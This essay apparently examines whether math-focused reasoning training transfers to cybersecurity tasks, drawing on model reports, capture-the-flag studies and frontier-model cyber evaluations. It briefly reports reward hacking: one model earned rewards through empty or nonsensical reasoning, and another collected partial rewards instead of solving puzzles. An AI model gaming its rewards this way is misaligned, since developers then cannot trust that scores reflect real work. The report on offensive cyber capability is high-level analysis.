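*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes nearly the experiment needed to test whether training on mathematics helps with security tasks, but it lists no security tests. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models on 48,000 mathematics problems, and separately trained the same models on 40,000 worked solutions. They also trained one model on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems, a comparison that a security study would need too. The listed tests cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, planning and general abilities.

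A rough version of the missing test would take very little work. The MMLU exam includes 100 questions on computer security, so any team with a mathematics-only model could report its score on those. This would be a poor measure of shared skill, because the questions mostly test knowledge. A small gain would also be hard to distinguish from chance, because a score of about 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

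Another approach is to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. Developers trained the early reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, and the models improved enormously at both. If much of that improvement carried over to security, these models should also have done much better than ordinary ones at security tasks. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tested models on analysing malware and reading threat reports, and its researchers were surprised to find no comparable gain for reasoning models like o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

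This result is evidence against a large automatic benefit from mathematics, but not against a small one. The released models differ in many ways besides their reasoning training. Analysing malware also takes specialist knowledge, and a model that lacks the relevant facts can't show much skill at combining them. The models are from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### Training on mathematics and security together

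A model called Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning provides more detailed evidence, though its training mixed the two subjects. It comes from Foundation AI, a team at the networking company Cisco, and has 8 billion parameters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, describe how they built it:

1. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 that had already read an extra 8 billion tokens of security text.
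2. They used supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples with written reasoning. More than a quarter of these concerned security, and about a third were mathematics or programming problems.
3. They used reinforcement learning on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The model attempted each task five times, and software marked each attempt right or wrong.

The team tested the model before and after the third stage. Its score on MATH, the set of competition problems, rose from 33.1% to 43.3%. If getting better at mathematics made the model better at security, its security scores should have risen too. Three of the ten clearly rose and the other seven hardly changed, as the table shows.

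| Security test | What the model has to do | Questions | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTIBench-ATE | Identify techniques in a description of an attack | 60 | 39.4 | 49.1 | +9.7 |
| CWE-Prediction | Classify recently reported software flaws | 3,000 | 64.4 | 70.4 | +6.0 |
| CTIBench-RCM | Classify reported software flaws | 1,000 | 69.5 | 75.3 | +5.8 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | Answer questions about threats | 2,500 | 68.4 | 69.1 | +0.7 |
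| SecEval | Answer general security questions | 1,225 | 84.3 | 84.8 | +0.5 |
| CTIBench-VSP | Rate how severe a flaw is | 1,000 | 85.3 | 85.6 | +0.3 |
| SecBench | Answer general security questions | 595 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 0.0 |
| CyberMetric-2000 | Answer questions about standards and publications | 2,000 | 84.7 | 84.3 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Security | Answer general security questions | 100 | 80.6 | 78.2 | −2.4 |
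| CTI-Reasoning | Answer questions that take several steps | 200 | 44.0 | 41.1 | −2.9 |

The two gains in classifying flaws are too large, on too many questions, to be luck. The gain on CTIBench-ATE is larger still, but that test has only 60 items. On the other seven tests, the average score fell by 0.6 points. The drop on MMLU-Security amounts to two or three questions and the drop on CTI-Reasoning to about six, so both are best read as no change.

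The simplest explanation for the gains is that the model was trained on security. The reinforcement learning included security tasks, and the previous stage included three public catalogues, which list individual flaws, types of flaw, and attackers' techniques. The right answers on all three improved tests come from these catalogues.

The model probably didn't memorize the answers, though. CWE-Prediction uses flaws reported in 2024 and 2025, which Yang and colleagues chose because the model hadn't been trained on them, and the model's score rose about as much on these as on the older flaws. But the model could have achieved this by learning a template of the typical features of each type of flaw, since new reports of a familiar type resemble earlier ones.

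The CTI-Reasoning result is the hardest to reconcile with the transfer claim. Yang and colleagues designed the test to measure multi-step reasoning, the ability that mathematics should exercise most. A shared skill should therefore have raised the model's score on this test, but the model did no better.

### Was the model's mathematics really better?

The rise in the MATH score looks more impressive than it was because the model started from a low score. The finished model scored 43.3%, while Meta's ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.9%. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, an earlier security model that Cisco built from the same base without the reasoning training, scored 43.6%. So the reinforcement learning mostly brought the model's mathematics back to the level of similar models.

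Comparing the two Cisco models removes the change in mathematics almost entirely. They scored practically the same on MATH, but the reasoning model got 70.4% on CWE-Prediction and the earlier one got 61.6%. The reasoning model therefore became better at classifying flaws without being any better at mathematics. (Its mathematics training could still have taught it a habit that MATH doesn't measure, but this evidence gives no particular reason to think so.)

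Better formatting could also have raised several scores at once. The marking software reads the answer from the last line of the response, so a model that puts it anywhere else gets no credit. DeepHat, a rival security model, did badly partly for this reason. During reinforcement learning, Foundation-Sec's score for following instructions rose from 71.0 to 83.7, and its score on HotpotQA, which tests combining information from several documents, rose from 9.6 to 54.8. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score on HotpotQA mainly to poor instruction-following, not to a lack of knowledge or reasoning. The same weakness may have held down some of the mathematics and security scores. If so, those scores would have risen together because the model learned to format its answers, without any transfer between the subjects.

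During training, the model learned to earn rewards by giving the correct final answer after empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes writing just the word "No" in place of the reasoning, so the team had to add a penalty. Because the model could answer at least some of its training tasks without any useful written reasoning, a higher score on similar tasks is weak evidence of better step-by-step reasoning.

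### Strong mathematicians and security specialists

The same report includes scores for other models, which show how loosely mathematics and security go together:

| Model | MATH | CWE-Prediction (classifying recent flaws) | CTI-Reasoning (questions in several steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 43.3 | 70.4 | 41.1 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 61.6 | 36.4 |
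| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.9 | 47.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 73.9 | 60.7 | 50.7 |
| Phi-4 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 44.4 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, is the best of these at mathematics. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores higher on all ten security tests, and both Cisco models are better at classifying flaws. Strong mathematics is not enough to do well at classifying flaws, and it isn't necessary either, since Foundation-Sec does well without it.

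On CTI-Reasoning, by contrast, the two general models that are best at mathematics also score highest, ahead of both specialists. This would make sense if multi-step questions depend on a skill shared with mathematics, while classifying flaws depends on specialist knowledge. But the evidence is weak, because there are only five models and they also differ in size and training data. Llama-3.3-70B has several times as many parameters as the others, which alone could explain its lead.

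### Training on cryptographic puzzles

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) studied transfer from cryptography, the part of security closest to mathematics, in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. They wrote software that generates capture-the-flag puzzles from 50 types of cryptographic scheme, ranging from ancient ciphers to deliberately weakened modern ones. For example, it can pick a random shift from 1 to 25 for a Caesar cipher, encode a hidden string with it and add a short story. A model that remembers only the common shifts would fail most of these puzzles, but the model in this study could run Python code, so it could try all 25 shifts.

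The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for about 250 steps, with eight attempts at each of four puzzles per step. A correct solution earned a reward of 1.0, and the model could earn smaller rewards for running code without errors (0.5), writing a valid request to run code (0.2) and formatting its answer correctly (0.1). All the training puzzles came from the easiest of three levels, because on harder ones the model learned to collect the smaller rewards instead of solving the puzzles.

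After training without hints, the model solved 88% of the easy test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives the original success rate as 35%, while its tables use 10%, the untrained model's score on the full test set. If the tables compare the trained model's score on easy puzzles with the untrained model's score on all puzzles, they overstate the gain, which could be closer to 53 percentage points than 78.

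The trained model was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of eight attempts. Part of what it learned was how to use its tool. Before training, it often wrote suitable code but made up an answer instead of waiting for the code to run. Its formatting improved mostly in the first 50 steps, but the share of training puzzles it solved rose gradually from about 10% to 30%, which suggests it was learning something beyond the format.

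The researchers then tried the model on two outside tests:

| Training method | picoCTF, solved at least once in eight attempts | Change | AICrypto, solved at least once in eight attempts | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With hints | 0.18 | +0.11 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Without hints | 0.08 | +0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Hints first, then none | 0.18 | +0.11 | 0.19 | +0.15 |

PicoCTF has 120 capture-the-flag tasks in six categories, such as cryptography, forensics and web security. A gain of 0.11 is about 13 extra tasks. That would be good evidence of transfer if those tasks came from outside cryptography, but Muzsai and colleagues don't give results by category. The model couldn't efficiently handle the files that come with 95 of the tasks, so the gains may come mainly from the other 25, some of which may be cryptographic puzzles much like the training ones. The model trained without hints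 barely improved, even though it was the most consistent on the original puzzles, so whatever carried over depended on details of the training.

The AICrypto results are harder to interpret than they look. It is a multiple-choice test with four to eight options per question. If one option is right, a program guessing at random among eight would find it at least once in eight attempts for about 66% of questions:

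$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^8 \approx 0.66$$

With four options, the figure would be 90%. A score of 0.19 is so far below this that the model must usually have either failed to give an answer the software could mark or kept giving the same wrong one. The rise of 0.15 could easily reflect better handling of an unfamiliar format, with no better grasp of cryptography.

This study shows that practice on generated puzzles can make a small model much better at similar puzzles, and perhaps somewhat better at other security tasks. It doesn't show that training on ordinary mathematics would have the same effect. Mathematics problems wouldn't have taught the model to wait for the results of its code unless it had also solved them with code.

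### Security scores of frontier models

The strongest models improved rapidly at security in the spring of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates at the highest level, "expert":

- 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5
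- 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview
- 52.4% for GPT-5.4
- 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7

The difference between the top two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, is within the margin of error. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave Mythos Preview 73%, so the two reports' scores for that model differ by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5. The 19-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much harder to attribute to error. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

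AISI also runs longer exercises on simulated company networks. One has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected network.

According to The Decoder, AISI sees this progress as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. This by-product hypothesis is broader than the claim that training on mathematics helps, since it could be true even if all the benefit came from programming. AISI's tests can't establish the hypothesis, because they measure what a finished model can do, not which part of its training was responsible.

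Anthropic makes a similar statement about its own model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026): "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." The paper attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In one of the company's tests, which involved turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, the previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

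Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But outsiders can't check it, and "explicitly" is ambiguous. The statement could be true even if the model practised finding and repairing faults in code, or trained on some security exercises but not on writing exploits. Either kind of practice would be much closer to the tested skill than mathematics is.

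### New flaws are new problems, but often of a known type

Tests based on published flaws can't rule out memorization, because the model may have read the solution. Carlini's team therefore also had Mythos Preview search widely used software for flaws that nobody had reported. The model found many, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues conclude that it must have discovered these flaws rather than recalled them.

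The discoveries rule out verbatim recall, much as an original proof does in mathematics, but the model may still be using templates. A previously unknown flaw can be an instance of a well-known mistake, such as using a number too large for the space that the program set aside for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said that it hadn't uncovered new classes of flaw. Human experts also mostly find known types of flaw, so success at this work is compatible with relying on a large stock of security templates.

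The model also had many chances to find flaws in OpenBSD, with about a thousand runs producing several dozen findings. Repeated runs are a sensible way to look for flaws, especially since software can confirm many of them automatically. But reinforcement learning also relies on many attempts and automatic checking.

### The case that developers trained for security directly

Some observers doubt the by-product hypothesis for that reason. They think Mythos Preview is so good at security because Anthropic trained it on security tasks, probably during reinforcement learning. They have no inside information and are inferring this from what usually works.

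Security suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Models have plenty of open software to practise on, and checking whether an attempt has succeeded is much easier than making it succeed. Anthropic already had systems for training models to write and repair code, and security exercises for testing whether its models were dangerous. Turning those exercises into training tasks would have taken little work. A model that was already good at programming would also succeed often enough at the start for the rewards to be useful.

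The argument also draws on the pattern of results. Making a model larger usually produces moderate improvements in many areas, while a sharp jump in one area usually follows targeted training. Mythos Preview improved a great deal at security, substantially at programming and less elsewhere, which is roughly what one would expect if its developers had concentrated on security and programming.

Epoch AI's figures support part of this. The research group combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Epoch AI is less sure how much Mythos Preview improved at finding them. Partner organizations reported far more flaws after its release, but they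 were also spending far more on looking, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In the heavily checked curl library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Targeted training would produce an uneven improvement. But there was also more room to improve at exploiting flaws, since the older models could rarely do it. Many of these tasks also take a long series of steps, so a slight gain in reliability at each step can look like a sudden, specialized improvement.

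Comparing progress in security with progress in programming generally gives another clue. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. By February 2026, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months for security tasks. Figures from METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks.

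The similar rates fit the by-product hypothesis, because improvements in programming could be driving both, but they fit deliberate training on both subjects equally well. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then went well beyond the security trend, while including Mythos Preview in the software figures shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Something specific to security seems to explain the difference. This is weak evidence, though, because the newest models had nearly reached the limit of what AISI's tasks could measure. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

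### Code, scale, tools and extra attempts

Frontier models would be poor evidence for transfer from mathematics to security even if no developer had trained them on security exercises, because their security skills could also come from training on code. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely, and the training data for code may also include repaired security flaws and discussions of them. Nobody outside the companies that develop these models can separate the effect of this material from the effect of mathematics.

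Larger models also store more facts and templates, including facts about security. This would raise their scores even if their general skill stayed the same.

Tools and computing budgets also affect performance. A model that can run a program, look at the result and try again has a great advantage over one that must work everything out in text. AISI found that success on its simulated networks was still rising at 100 million tokens per attempt, and that the newest models benefited most from more tokens. Some of their advantage at security may therefore come from being able to work productively for a long time. That could well be a general skill, and practice on long mathematics problems might help to build it, but so would practice on long programming projects.

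The improvement between two versions of Mythos Preview is strong evidence that training affects performance on security tasks. The first version that AISI tested finished the 32-step exercise in three of ten attempts and never finished a second exercise, which simulates an industrial control system. A newer version finished the first exercise in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. If the two versions share the same pretraining, as seems likely, the improvement came from further training and not from a larger network. AISI did not report what that training contained.

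### How to separate the explanations

Shared skill and added security knowledge should help with different problems. In the toy model of test scores, shared skill raises $s$ and knowledge raises $r$. To illustrate the contrast with invented figures, suppose a model can recall solutions to 60% of familiar security problems and none of the unfamiliar ones, and solves 20% of the problems whose solutions it can't recall.

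| | Accuracy on familiar problems | Accuracy on unfamiliar problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before extra training | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Skill improves ($s$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4) | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Knowledge improves ($r$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on familiar problems) | 0.84 | 0.20 |

Better skill raises accuracy by 8 points on familiar problems and 20 points on unfamiliar ones. More knowledge raises it by 16 points, but only on familiar problems.

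This pattern can't settle the matter alone, because direct training on security may also build skill. A model that practises thousands of varied security exercises could learn to search and check its work, and so improve on unfamiliar problems without any mathematics. To find out where a skill came from, researchers have to control the training. They could start with one base model and make five versions:

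- one with no extra training
- one trained on mathematics, without problems that closely resemble cryptography
- one trained on programming, without security material
- one trained on security
- one trained only to follow instructions and lay out answers correctly

All the trained versions should learn from their own attempts, since Huan and colleagues found that this on-policy training transfers best. They should also get the same number of attempts and the same amount of compute. The last version controls for gains from formatting, which may have inflated the scores in both the Cisco study and the cryptography study.

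The test needs security problems that are certain to be new to the models. Researchers could invent a small programming language, write programs in it and plant in each a fault that reveals a hidden string. These programs wouldn't be in the training data, and the exercise wouldn't help anyone attack a real system. Each problem should come with a page explaining the language and any security ideas that the solver needs. Otherwise the mathematics-trained model might fail because it lacks a few facts, and the researchers would mistake this for a lack of skill. Constraint problems and cryptography should have their own scores.

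The number of problems matters as well. If two versions each solve about 40% of the problems, researchers would need roughly 770 problems for a difference of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.025^2} \approx 770$$

Giving every version the same problems would reduce this number somewhat. Even then, some of the Cisco tests have only 60, 100 or 200 questions, which is too few to detect a modest amount of transfer.

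If mathematics teaches a skill that security tasks also use, the mathematics version should beat both the untrained version and the formatting version on the invented problems, while gaining little on questions about real security catalogues. If only the programming version improves, frontier models' progress in security may still be a by-product, but of programming rather than mathematics. If only the security version improves, that would be evidence against the by-product hypothesis, at least for models of that size. Larger models may well give different results, because they start with more skills that training could bring out.

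Only the companies can run this experiment on frontier models, and training several versions of one would be very expensive. They could get part of the answer more cheaply by publishing a model's security scores before and after each stage of training, and the share of tasks in each stage that involved security. If most of the improvement came before the model was trained on any security tasks, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

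## What follows for reading test scores and forecasting progress?

A language model that beats an older one at mathematics usually beats it at programming, science and most other tests too. A general skill would produce this pattern, but so would developers adding data and computing power in every field at once. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations, which lead to different forecasts, especially for fields with little training data.

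### How one number can summarize many tests

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares the rankings of the same models on about fifteen benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing very old models with very new ones, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, whatever caused the improvement.

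Researchers often summarize such correlations with principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. Suppose there are three tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Since the tests are interchangeable, the first component weights them equally. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, so each weight is $1/\sqrt{3}$, and the variance of the first component is

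$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{z_1 + z_2 + z_3}{\sqrt{3}}\right) = \frac{3 + 6 \times 0.8}{3} = 2.6$$

The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or about 87% of it. With $K$ tests that all have the same correlation $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

A large first component is therefore mostly another way of stating that the tests correlate. It isn't further evidence of a single skill.

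The cause remains open because different causes can produce the same correlation. Suppose model $i$'s score on test $j$ is $t_i + e_{ij}$, where $t_i$ is the same for all of the model's tests and $e_{ij}$ is specific to one test. If $t$ has a variance of 4 and $e$ has a variance of 1, any two tests have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. Here $t$ could be a skill the model uses on every test, or it could be the amount of practice material its developer bought for each field. If a company doubles its material in law, medicine and chess every year, all three scores will climb together even if practice in law never helps with chess.

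### How strong is the general factor?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

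Studies from 2026 found that a single factor accounted for larger shares of the variance on smaller sets of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a share of 75%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. He gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people taking different mental tests.

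Release dates explain part of this. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark's scores, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment to a July 2026 leaderboard. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve tests, the main factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

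Adjusting for dates doesn't isolate a shared skill. If models gain general skill every year, the adjustment removes some of that gain along with everything else that improved. What remains may still reflect spending, because a company that outspends its rivals in a given month can do so in every field. Model size causes the same problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard looked like a proxy for parameter count. A larger model may have more skill, more stored facts or both.

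Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened as reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the earlier group had only eight models and the later one only four. Correlations also tend to shrink when the models in a group are about equally good, because more of the difference between their scores is noise. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor, so there is little reason to think that the general factor has split into several.

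Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for these numbers. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because companies are spending heavily on specialized training data. This spending is reasonable but weak evidence, since companies might buy specialized data even if general skill were also growing.

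### What uneven ability shows

Epoch AI's second component is much smaller than the first and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating a computer over many steps but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming tasks of this kind, and its models did not automatically become exceptional at mathematics. This suggests that transfer between skills has limits, though the models compared date from 2025 or earlier.

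There is better statistical evidence that one number, though a very good summary of the tests, leaves out a little information. Zhu held back each of four tests that imitate paid professional work and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of the other tests explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors also predicted the remaining benchmarks better. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

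Arithmetic nearly guarantees the mostly negative correlations that Krakauer interprets as specialization hidden by the general factor. After he removed the first component from five tests, the average correlation between the remaining scores was −0.24. That component weighted the tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. High scores on some tests therefore require low scores on others, and even random noise would give an average correlation of about −1/4. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and difficult science questions and between school word problems and short programming exercises.

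A strong general factor also doesn't measure abilities that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test can't affect the first component. Even if no model could learn an unfamiliar trade by watching someone do it, the general factor could still account for 90% of the variance on today's benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to Epoch AI's index and runs into a related problem. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both.

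The common factor is therefore general across the tests that developers and evaluators have thought of, which may not include the tasks that matter in a new field. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* treats uneven ability as strong evidence of a deeper limit, because models failed at tasks that should have been easy given their other abilities. It adds that later success on the same tasks would be no evidence of progress towards AGI, since developers could fix the published failures. This is a fair objection to reusing the same problems, but success on new problems that expose the same weakness should still count as evidence, because a fix for a few examples wouldn't help with those.

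### The "hungry for domain data" hypothesis

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, considers what would happen if models improved mainly where they had relevant training data. Its author once thought that human-level performance on the SAT, the US university admissions exam, would mean AGI. Models went on to do very well on it but remained mediocre at many other tasks.

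The "hungry for domain data" hypothesis has three parts:

- Developers are approaching the limit of the text that people have written. The post cites an estimate from Epoch AI that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.
- Further training will need artificial data or far more data from each particular field, and some fields can't easily supply either.
- Models won't generalize well enough to make up for the shortage.

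Progress would then depend on how easily a field can produce data. Mathematics, programming and digital games would advance fastest, because software can generate problems and check the answers. Fields where companies can use models and record the results, such as office administration, would come later. Medicine would be slower, since living bodies are hard to simulate and experiments on them are expensive. The author thinks simulated practice could also teach robots the mechanics of moving objects, but is less sure that it could prepare them for the variety of people's homes.

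Long tasks would be a problem in every field because examples of them are scarce. 10,000 hours of recorded work could contain 10,000 one-hour tasks but only about 60 month-long ones. Long projects are also often open-ended, so a model may have learned suitable methods but be unable to select and order them. The author therefore warns against assuming that progress on the well-defined tasks in METR's tests will carry over directly to real research.

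The way developers now train models gives the hypothesis some support. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how developers prepare data one field at a time and build many simulated environments just to teach a model a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. A person learns to use a browser from far less practice and can then do a wider range of things. The comparison shows that models learn inefficiently, but practice on one set of tasks may still improve a model's performance on others.

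The author gives only about a 20% chance that this effect seriously slows AI progress compared with forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's median timelines. Models could depend mostly on accumulated knowledge without much of a slowdown if companies kept finding data, or if models became good enough to write better simulations or work out a field's principles from existing data. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how likely models are to depend mostly on accumulated knowledge.

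Models have plenty of data on AI research, because much of the work is programming and companies deliberately train models to do it. Models might speed up the research without transforming it if researchers still had to choose the experiments and wait for the results. In the post's scenario for that case, a tenfold speed-up arrives over several hard years. If models instead learned the underlying principles of AI research, they could overtake the best human researchers much sooner.

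### A small general skill that grows with scale

The opposing view is that models have a modest general skill that improves as developers make them larger and train them longer. This skill would matter more on long tasks, since a model is less likely to have memorized everything one requires.

The toy model of test scores illustrates this if each step of a task counts as a small problem. A model recalls what to do at a share $r$ of the steps and uses general skill, with success rate $s$, at the rest. If every step has to be right, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

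$$P = \left(r + (1-r)s\right)^n$$

Suppose the model can recall 95% of the steps. If $s$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its success rate per step rises only from 96% to 98%. On a task with 5 steps, its chance of success goes from 82% to 90%. With 50 steps, it goes from 13% to 36%, so the same improvement in skill nearly triples its chance of success.

But more data could have the same effect. If $s$ stayed at 0.2 and the share of steps the model could recall rose from 95% to 97.5%, its success rate per step would also rise to 98%. Rapid progress on long programming tasks is therefore compatible with both views. To distinguish them, researchers would have to look at long tasks in fields where the model had little to recall.

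The two sides also disagree about how people manage long projects. One side argues that a student who had done only varied school projects of about eight hours each would probably struggle with a year-long project at first but learn to manage it along the way, because a general ability to learn from experience would make up for the lack of long examples. The other side replies that people who do research well have usually practised on projects of similar length. Even so, they need only a few such projects, while models currently need far more practice, so some difference in general learning ability seems likely.

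### An earlier statement of the disagreement

In June 2024, Egg Syntax argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that forecasts depend heavily on whether language models can reason in general, meaning think carefully, step by step, including in new situations. If they couldn't, and neither larger models nor added tools could make up for it, Egg Syntax expected dangerous AGI to require at least one more breakthrough. If they could, Egg Syntax thought it much more plausible that further scaling would soon produce an automated AI researcher.

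The evidence at the time was mixed. Models could do a lot of mathematics and programming, but they failed at rearranging stacks of blocks when researchers replaced the usual words with unrelated ones. Some failures might have come from small errors adding up over many steps rather than from a missing ability. Egg Syntax put the chance that the existing approach would lead to original AI research at 65%, but was unwilling to bet either way at those odds.

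Four months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) raised the estimate to 80%, mainly because of new results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles, compared with a previous best of 57.6%, and 52.8% of the disguised versions, compared with less than 5% for earlier models.

This is strong evidence that the earlier failures did not reflect a permanent limit. Familiarity still mattered, since o1-preview scored 45 percentage points higher when the puzzles used the usual words. Some of that gap may not come from memory, because the disguised puzzles used English words in strange ways and would be harder for people too.

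In a later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, Egg Syntax considers the question answered and sees no fundamental limit that would stop language models from reaching AGI. The summary gives an 85% chance that they will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will match most people at most mental tasks. Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without obstacles such as a shortage of data. The domain-data hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that assumption, so someone could accept these estimates and still expect a slowdown.

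### Predictions for fields with little training data

The two views differ most clearly in fields that developers have neglected, such as the repair of church organs.

| Situation | If progress depends on domain data | If general skill is growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers add no data for the field | Scores hardly change in new models | Scores rise, though less than in fields with new data |
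| A new model gets a few worked examples from the field | It needs about as many as older models did | It needs fewer |
| Tasks in the field get longer | New models fall further behind their performance in data-rich fields | New models improve on long tasks as well as short ones |

Scores could be rising both because developers add training data and because general skill grows. Suppose scores rise by 30 points in a field where developers added data and by 6 points in a neglected field of similar difficulty. If general skill helps equally in both, it explains about a fifth of the gain in the first field and all of the gain in the second. The UK AI Security Institute's idea that security skills arose as a by-product would support the view that general skill is growing, but only if developers had not trained for security directly.

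Epoch AI suggests looking for an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders have trouble choosing one because they don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also get more attention, so the well-known ones may make models look narrower than they are.

Epoch AI expects that even if the contingent view is right, models will still improve at most things for as long as companies can afford each improvement. Under the growing-skill view, models could make some progress even where nobody pays for it. Forecasts of progress in programming might therefore be similar under both views, but forecasts for organ repair should differ.

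### Advice for evaluators and forecasters

Evaluators should report scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems separately. A combined score of 70% could mean 70% on both, or 95% on familiar problems and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A lower score on the unfamiliar problems might only mean that they are harder, so evaluators should check that the two sets are equally hard by giving both to people who haven't seen either.

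They should also include fields in which developers did not train the model, and ask developers to confirm this. When a company releases a model trained for one field, tests in other fields before and after that training would measure transfer directly. The LessWrong post proposes some tests that would be hard to pass with familiar methods alone. One is a chess variant in which controlling the centre of the board is a mistake. Another makes a model unlearn a principle and checks whether it can work the principle out again. People often fall into traps like the chess variant too, so the fair comparison is with people who have had the same amount of time to adjust.

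Every score should be reported with its cost and the number of attempts, because extra spending or attempts can raise a score even when the model is no more skilled. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post, the o3 preview scored about 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize reported that the version that scored 87.5% used about 172 times as much computing power.

Zhu recommends that designers of a new benchmark check whether it is still distinct from existing tests after adjusting for release dates, and whether several factors predict its scores better than a single average does. These checks can show that a benchmark measures something extra, but not whether it is skill or stored knowledge. Zhu also advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, since a ranking that mixes old and new models mostly reflects their age.

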